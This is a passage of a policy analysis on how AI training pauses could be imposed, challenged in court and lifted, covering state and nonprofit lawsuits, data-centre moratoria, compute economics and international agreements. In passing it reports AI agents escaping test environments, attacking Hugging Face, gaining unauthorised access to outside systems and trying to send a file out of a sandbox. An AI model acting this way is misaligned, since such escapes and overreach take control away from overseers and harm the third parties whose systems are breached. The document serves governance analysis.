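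The agreement had no fixed end date. *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that the state would not enforce the law until at least 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. But xAI did not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopted its final rules, and Colorado had not begun writing them. By June, enforcement was still on hold, and the state had a replacement law, SB 26-189, whose requirements the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) called substantially lighter.

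Colorado probably had other reasons to give way besides the federal intervention. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the Act when he signed it, lawmakers had already delayed it once, and a group Polis had convened was proposing a narrower version. A state whose leaders supported a training pause might fight harder, but they might still prefer an agreed delay to defending the pause against both the industry and the Justice Department.

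### Pauses on data centres

States and towns can slow AI development indirectly by refusing new data centres. They have long controlled how people use land, and the Supreme Court's ruling on Lake Tahoe makes a short building pause fairly safe from compensation claims. Even Trump's December order said the bill he wanted should generally leave states' data-centre rules alone.

In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, paused new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large project, and the developer withdrew it. Many other towns and counties have adopted pauses of several months to a year while they write zoning rules. These local pauses are vulnerable to legal challenge where the state has kept the relevant power for itself, as Colorado had with fracking.

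Statewide pauses have been harder to enact. In April 2026 Maine's legislature approved a pause on large data centres until late 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill, and legislators failed to override the veto.

A pause on building data centres does not stop a company from using the ones it already has, and if one state refuses construction, the company may simply build in another. The pause also restrains uses of AI that nobody considers dangerous, because it does not distinguish between training a model and running one. Such pauses would start to limit training only if many states acted together for long enough to cause a shortage of computing power.

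### The requests to stop OpenAI

Several plaintiffs have asked judges directly to order a halt. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on children and its alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court.

On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the injunction would bar the company from developing "any artificial intelligence models" without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. It would also restrict how OpenAI collects children's data and describes its product. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* adds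 that the motion is directed at five OpenAI entities and at Altman personally.

Florida's motion relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements. A few days before the state filed it, Altman told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) quotes the state as calling the motion a rare request that the defendants "publicly endorsed". OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that safety policies should cover the whole industry. It resumed training three days later, which weakened its argument about the pause.

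Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the public. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

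That last request fits their evidence poorly. The suits mainly allege that an existing chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves or others. If a judge agreed, the natural remedy would be to change or restrict the chatbot. Six of the eight had earlier made a demand that fit its evidence more closely. They were among fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI telling it to stop the tests that had led to the Hugging Face attack until it could show that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

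### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI division, in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative.

They rely on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by developing systems they can't control. The complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, alleges that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". It cites the executives' warnings, the escapes from test environments and the growing use of AI to develop more AI.

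Press accounts differ on how broad an order the plaintiffs want. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes a bar on developing "the most advanced AI models", but also on further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which could stop routine improvements to existing chatbots. Atkins (2026) calls the request a freeze. Neither account mentions an end date or a condition for resuming, and without one the order would be closer to a ban than a pause.

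California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later in the same court, also alleging a public nuisance and breaches of the unfair competition law. But Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, not to stop all development. OpenAI complained that he was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Texas also sued OpenAI in October, over deception and harm to users.

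| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Restriction on development sought | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | Motion pending in mid-November; no known ruling |
| Eight states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned | No known ruling |
| Four nonprofits | Five developers | No further development of the most advanced models | No known ruling |
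| California | OpenAI | Changes to how it develops and tests models | No known ruling |

The federal government might try to block the states' suits, but it has had trouble doing this elsewhere. In April 2026, a U.S. District Court dismissed the federal government's attempt to stop Hawaii from suing fossil-fuel companies in state court (*USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026). Hawaii had argued that the United States lacked standing.

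### Who is entitled to ask for a halt

Earlier requests of this kind failed in federal court. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer living in Hawaii, asked for an order keeping OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted stronger safety measures. He wrote in "Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT" (*Scientific American*) that he wanted a pause rather than a permanent ban.

In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* for lack of standing. The judge objected that the plaintiff described things AI "could" or "may" do, and that none of them would affect him differently from other residents. His expertise in AI policy did not give him a personal stake. The judge quoted an earlier California ruling in which the court reminded people suing over AI's risks to humanity that they were in a court, "not a town hall meeting". The plaintiff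 also had not shown that an order against OpenAI would help when its competitors could go on selling similar systems.

Hunt could amend most of his claims, and he again asked for an injunction. OpenAI opposed the request in October 2025, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

The newer plaintiffs have avoided some of these problems. State courts do not have to apply the federal rules on standing. Standing is rarely an issue for attorneys general, because legislatures authorise them to enforce consumer law for the public; the Florida Attorney General's Office cites such a statute in its complaint. The nonprofits face a stricter test, because since 2004 California has required private plaintiffs under its unfair competition law to have lost money or property. In 2023, the state's supreme court let a doctors' association meet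 that test by showing it had diverted staff time to respond to an insurer's policy. A nonprofit that can show similar spending on AI risks, not counting the cost of the lawsuit, may therefore qualify.

Suing five developers also gives the nonprofits a better answer to the point about competitors, though Chinese developers and other American ones could still continue developing AI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) mentions a report that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba tried to send a file out of a sandboxed test.

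### How certain the harm must be

In the Hawaii case, OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product (MLex, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). That argument was stronger before July 2026. Bonta's office alleges at least 80 incidents, some involving access to the systems of outside companies and governments.

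These incidents make another break-in easier to predict, but they are much weaker evidence of a catastrophe. Courts can act before a nuisance has hurt anyone. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a hazardous-waste site because experts had shown that dangerous leaks or explosions were highly probable. The nonprofits would have difficulty meeting that standard with executives' warnings. CBS News cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI development ends disastrously. That is alarming from the head of an AI company, but it is an opinion about the whole future of AI and doesn't measure what the next training run will do.

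Florida argues for an easier test. According to Tom's Hardware, the state says its consumer law requires it to show only a "clear legal right" to an injunction, which it can do by showing that it is likely to win. If the court agrees, Florida will not have to prove irreparable harm separately, but it would still have to show that developing new models is itself an unfair or deceptive practice. Misleading parents about ChatGPT might well be such a practice, but a judge could stop that by ordering OpenAI to change its claims.

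Judges have also disagreed about whether nuisance law covers products. A California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected the theory in an opioid case in 2021. The California ruling helps the nonprofits and Bonta, although the paint makers had promoted a product already known to be poisonous.

### Whether a judge could run a pause

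Even a judge who accepted that AI development is dangerous might hesitate to regulate it. In Hawaii, OpenAI also argued that such claims raised policy questions unsuitable for courts (MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025)), but the judge did not need to decide this. A similar doctrine lets California judges decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy. The pending bills in Congress could strengthen the argument against court involvement, since they show legislators working on the same question.

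The wording would also cause problems, as it did in the oil-leasing case. The phrase "any artificial intelligence models" would cover even a spam filter. There is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values, so OpenAI could not know when it had satisfied the eight states. Florida's requirement for outside approval is easier to check, as long as the order names the approver and the standard.

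Judges have supervised technology companies with expert help. After the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a three-member technical committee spent years monitoring the company's compliance with its settlement. A court could appoint similar experts to monitor OpenAI's training. But Microsoft had agreed to the settlement, and the committee did not have to decide whether a new product might be catastrophic.

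A case about genetically engineered bacteria suggests that a court order against one poorly contained type of AI training would last longer than an order against all AI development. In 1984, at the request of the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin, a federal judge halted the first approved outdoor test of such bacteria and barred the National Institutes of Health from approving any other outdoor releases. The next year, an appeals court kept the halt on that test but removed the wider bar. The scientists carried out their test in 1987. Rifkin won because officials had not properly assessed the environmental effects, so the case does not show that a court will stop a private company for being dangerous.

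### How a court-ordered pause could be lifted

A developer that lost would immediately appeal and ask for a stay. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order that requires a company to do something, but not one that forbids it from doing something. A simple freeze on training would therefore remain in force unless a higher court intervened, but an order to install new safeguards might be suspended automatically.

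Money could be an obstacle before that. A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California must usually provide security for the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. For the hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips, those losses could be as much as $200 million in six months, and the nonprofits have sued five companies. California exempts governments from this requirement, and Florida judges may waive it for the state.

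The judge can also modify or dissolve the order later. In Florida, a company can ask for this at any time and is entitled to a hearing within five days of requesting one. In California, a judge can change or dissolve the order if the facts or the law have changed materially, or if justice requires it. A developer would probably point to repaired containment and new outside evaluators. The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI's August repairs did not prevent the September escape.

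Florida's statute makes injunctions "effective throughout the state", but OpenAI has its main offices in San Francisco and can train wherever it has chips. A Florida judge could probably restrict ChatGPT in Florida, but might decide that the statute doesn't authorize stopping a training run elsewhere. The San Francisco court is better placed to control decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic make at their headquarters.

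The plaintiffs can also end a pause by settling. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the eight states' claims resemble claims that states settled with Meta in August 2026. If offered stronger protections for children and a large payment, an attorney general might drop the demand about self-improving models, which is the hardest part of the case to prove.

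## What would press for an early end to a training pause

A pause on AI training could survive every lawsuit and still end early because the people who imposed it came under pressure to lift it. Most of that pressure would probably come from investors and from fear of foreign rivals. Idle chips would add less pressure than their price suggests.

### Lost revenue and investor losses

Developers could keep selling their existing products during a pause on training, but they would lose the extra revenue they expected from their next models, and their share prices depend heavily on that revenue. When Democrats won the midterms in November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 9.3 percent in one day, AMD's 17.3 percent and those of the data-centre company CoreWeave 9.8 percent. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* attributes the sell-off to worries about scrutiny of data centres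 and slower AI development. The shares fell before Congress had restricted anything, but investors were reacting to everything they expected from a Democratic Congress, so the fall doesn't measure the cost of a pause alone.

The whole Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent that day, so the losses reached pension funds and ordinary savers. The coal and fracking pauses had no comparable effect. According to the Associated Press, President Trump regards AI as an engine for the stock market. A long slump would therefore give him a reason of his own to end a pause.

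The industry's campaign money may be less useful. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's analysis of the two largest AI super PAC networks, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, then largely stopped once it became clear how the public felt about AI and data centres. Companies would probably find it easier to lobby the officials who decide when a pause ends than to win votes for ending it.

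### What an idle cluster loses in a day

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the hardware lasts five years, the buildings and other equipment last fifteen, and everything loses value evenly, the hardware loses $16.4 million a day and the rest loses $2.6 million. The total is $19 million a day per gigawatt, or about $3.5 billion over six months. Older clusters lose much less. xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had $7 billion of hardware according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which would lose $3.8 million a day.

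The owner could recover some of this by using the chips to run existing models or by renting them out. A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), puts the contract price of roughly a gigawatt of compute at about $12 billion a year, or $33 million a day. If electricity costs $2 million a day when every chip is running, the owner would recover the following amounts.

| Chips put to other work | At the 2025 price | At half that price |
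|---|---|---|
| All | $31 million a day (more than the full loss) | $14 million (76% of the loss) |
| Half | $15 million (81%) | $7 million (38%) |

The rental price is a rough estimate and may not last. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for running models was growing much faster than supply. But in November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* showed that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. During a pause, every developer would also be looking for other uses for its chips at the same time.

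Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they used 40 percent and a pause freed half of that, a fifth of the world's supply would need other uses, and prices would fall. But computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate the market absorbs a similar amount of new capacity roughly every three months.

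A pause might also free far fewer chips than that. At the three companies Epoch AI examined, final training runs used only a small share of the computing power for research and development, and most of the rest went to experiments and other work. A ban on only large final runs would leave most chips in use.

Idle chips would be a weak reason to end a six-month pause, unless the law stopped companies from using them at all. Companies that rent their chips have more to lose, because they owe rent whether or not they can train. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its compute spending is growing fourfold each year. Some of that capacity already serves customers, but a company that had reserved much more for its next model would have to find another use for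 it.

### How far behind the rivals are

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's current lag may be shorter than seven months.

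Opponents of a pause treat these lags as the time US developers could stop before rivals caught up. If only US developers stopped, open-weight models would match the paused American models after four months, and Chinese developers as a whole would match them after seven. A six-month pause would use up most of the US lead over China, and an 18-month pause would leave American companies nearly a year behind.

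Supporters reply that the lag shows how quickly companies can follow a leader, not how quickly they would advance without one. Epoch AI points out that companies behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders and skip much of the costly experimentation. If American companies stopped releasing better models, their followers would have to pay for more of those experiments themselves. Chinese developers are also short of the best chips. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. In November the department moved against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in other countries.

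Both sides have a point, but the supporters' argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones, because a developer seven months behind still has seven months of American work to copy and would hardly slow down during a six-month pause. The gap would probably shrink quickly at first and then more slowly. Pressure to end the pause would therefore build within the first year, as Chinese models caught up with American ones.

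Pressure to compete with China would affect the president more than most voters. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll in which slightly fewer than half of US adults rated competing with China as extremely or very important for the government, while about eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control.

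### Whether developers would simply catch up

Critics also argue that a pause would achieve little because developers would catch up as soon as it ended. Chip makers would keep delivering chips, and researchers would keep finding better training methods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 1.6 times in six months. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, they would become about 1.7 times as efficient in six months. Together, these gains would make the first training run after a six-month pause equivalent to one about 2.7 times as large as the last run before it. On this view, the sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress because nobody would have tested the models in between.

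The calculation assumes that chips and methods would improve at the usual rate during the pause. Methods would improve more slowly if the pause also covered large experiments, because researchers need those to learn which ideas work at scale. Companies might also order fewer chips if they didn't know when they could train again, but this effect would be slow. Praveen Agrawal, a bank executive, told NDTV that data centres already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028, even if politicians restrict new construction.

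The pause could still be worthwhile if developers caught up afterwards, because the government could have used the six months to write tests and the companies could have repaired their containment systems. And if American developers could get back within weeks to where they would have been without the pause, they could presumably regain much of their lead over China. Opponents who say both that a pause is futile and that it would lose the race have to explain why even a brief loss of the lead would be decisive. Nobody has tested the catch-up argument on AI, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's own halts were too short and too partial.

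### A fixed threshold covers less every year

Better methods also weaken the pause while it is in force. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁶ operations to train and the law bans training runs of 10²⁵ or more. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, developers can reach that capability below the threshold after log 10 ÷ log *g* years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after 6 months | After 18 months | Falls below 10²⁵ after |
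|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 years |

The slower rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch researchers that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. The faster rate allows for the possibility that AI systems are now speeding up the research.

A fixed threshold would therefore work reasonably well for six months. But a pause meant to last until new rules take effect would more realistically need eighteen months, because Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in the SAFE AI draft would take that long to come into force. By then, the threshold might no longer prevent the capability that prompted it, and companies above the threshold could fairly complain that they were burdened by a rule that no longer worked.

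Under the House bill, the head of the new AI department would adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard. At the slower rate, the threshold would have to fall by two thirds each year to keep covering the same capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel revise the limit using a broad set of capability tests. The panel would lower the limit when a model reached a given score with less computing power than earlier models had needed. It would leave a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

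Lowering the threshold would extend the pause to smaller companies and eventually universities, creating new opponents. The power to adjust the threshold could also be used to end the pause quietly. If the final law let the secretary raise it, an increase to 10²⁷ would exempt many training runs without a vote in Congress.

### Fading memory and new incidents

A pause that follows an accident may lose support as people forget the accident. In September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms. The election calendar had a lot to do with this, and voters were still interested in the issue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent said AI and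 data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

The exit poll probably overstates how much voters were thinking about escaped AI agents. Its question covered AI and data centres together, and many people oppose data centres because of electricity bills. Days before the election, HR NEWS reported that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes.

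New incidents would remind people of the danger, and more are likely even during a pause because companies would keep running existing models. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of which it attributed to malicious actors. But if criminals used an old model or a foreign one, opponents of the pause could argue that halting new training in the United States had not addressed the problem.

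### Public opinion and the companies that might benefit

Public opinion favours a slowdown, which should make politicians wary of ending a pause without a good reason. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 percent of US adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the pace is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the poll's own summary, adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers. But people who say AI is moving too fast have not been asked to give anything up. Most also rate economic growth as highly important, so support could fall if a pause coincided with a stock-market slump.

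Some AI companies might want a pause to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic already have popular products, and a pause would block any competitor that needed a larger training run to match them. The two companies could also spend less on their next models and use more of their chips to serve paying customers. This is an inference from their incentives, and neither company has said it.

The leading companies' interest in a pause would probably not last long. Within about four months, their customers might be able to get comparable open-weight models from developers abroad at a lower price. The leaders would then need better models to keep those customers. Companies that were behind when the pause began would want it lifted from the start.

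### How an international agreement could end

Fear of rivals would be a weaker reason to lift a pause if the rivals had agreed to stop too. In a paper for a 2026 workshop on AI governance, Finke considers how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China limit the computing power used to train a model, while some other countries stay outside the agreement. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is damage to reputation.

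Finke surveys nine treaties on weapons and the environment, and finds none that says what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mainly set out how a single country can leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many countries do not recognise it. (Finke gives the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty requires three.)

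The paper then rates possible conditions for raising the computing limit. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the risk has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. Finke also considers how much freedom a condition leaves each country and whether earlier treaties have used a similar one. The table shows the ratings.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
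|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that a new body writes later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

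Each option has a weakness. If companies expect a limit to expire on a fixed date, they can prepare a burst of training for the day after. A country that wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose, and a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them. A global project might never start, because it would require unusual cooperation between governments.

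Finke recommends combining several of these. The limits would last five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. If the countries hadn't agreed on conditions by then, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. Any country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a signatory that gave notice immediately could resume training by the time the data centre was finished.

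Because the agreement's limits would expire after five years, a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and wait. A default like the whaling commission's would prevent this but would probably attract fewer signatures.

Finke also focuses on when to raise the limit, although a limit on computing power may need to fall as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, developers could do the same work after five years with about 1/243 of the computing power. The paper acknowledges that this kind of limit would not stop AI development.

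### Checking that nobody is training

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose ways for governments to check that their rivals have stopped. Chip makers could build in a limit on the number of operations, or make chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Governments could keep a register of advanced chips, require sellers to identify their customers, and audit data centres' records. They concede that much of the hardware is not ready, so early checks would have to rely on registers and inspections.

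Expiring licences would help reveal cheating. They would also prevent a government from ending the pause simply by failing to enforce it, because large clusters would stop unless officials renewed their licences.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that governments should build such a system, which they call an "Off Switch", before deciding whether to use it. They favour an eventual worldwide halt until researchers have "justified confidence" that they can continue without catastrophic risk, which they say could take decades. Having the system already in place would let governments start a pause quickly and reassure each other that they are complying. But it would not make the condition for ending the pause clearer, and a halt lasting decades would face every pressure described here for much longer.

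Inspectors would also struggle to tell some kinds of training from ordinary use. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which is also what a model does in ordinary use. A company that had moved its chips to running existing products could move some of them back to training without an obvious change in the data centre.

### Designs that would make early lifting less likely

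Narrowing a pause reduces the number of people who want to end it. If the government stopped only reinforcement learning with access to outside tools, for example, developers could continue most of their other work, investors would lose less, and fewer chips would need new uses. But capabilities would continue to rise, so a narrow pause is a better response to a specific failure, such as agents escaping during training, than to a general fear of superintelligence.

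Having an independent party decide whether the end condition has been met would make it harder to declare success for political or commercial reasons. A White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor is less independent if the developer chooses and pays it. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, but these evaluators would work for an administration that might want training to resume. Congress could require both the auditors and the evaluators to approve a restart, so that neither the company nor the president could end the pause alone.

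Officials could also let training resume in stages. They could double the computing limit each time a developer passed a set of tests, and restore the previous limit after a serious incident. Two doublings would cover the 2.7-fold jump in the catch-up example, with a round of testing after each. Regaining something at each stage would give companies a reason to cooperate. But if officials began approving increases routinely, the pause would end gradually without anyone having decided that training was safe.

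Reciprocal terms would address the fear of rivals most directly. The United States could promise to continue its pause for as long as China kept to the same limit, and name a body to decide whether China had broken it. Requiring a published finding would stop either government from using mere suspicion as an excuse. But if China had agreed to nothing, the same clause would let any Chinese developer end the American pause by starting a large training run. A first pause by the United States alone would therefore be easier to sustain if it were shorter than the measured lag, so less than seven months and perhaps as little as four.
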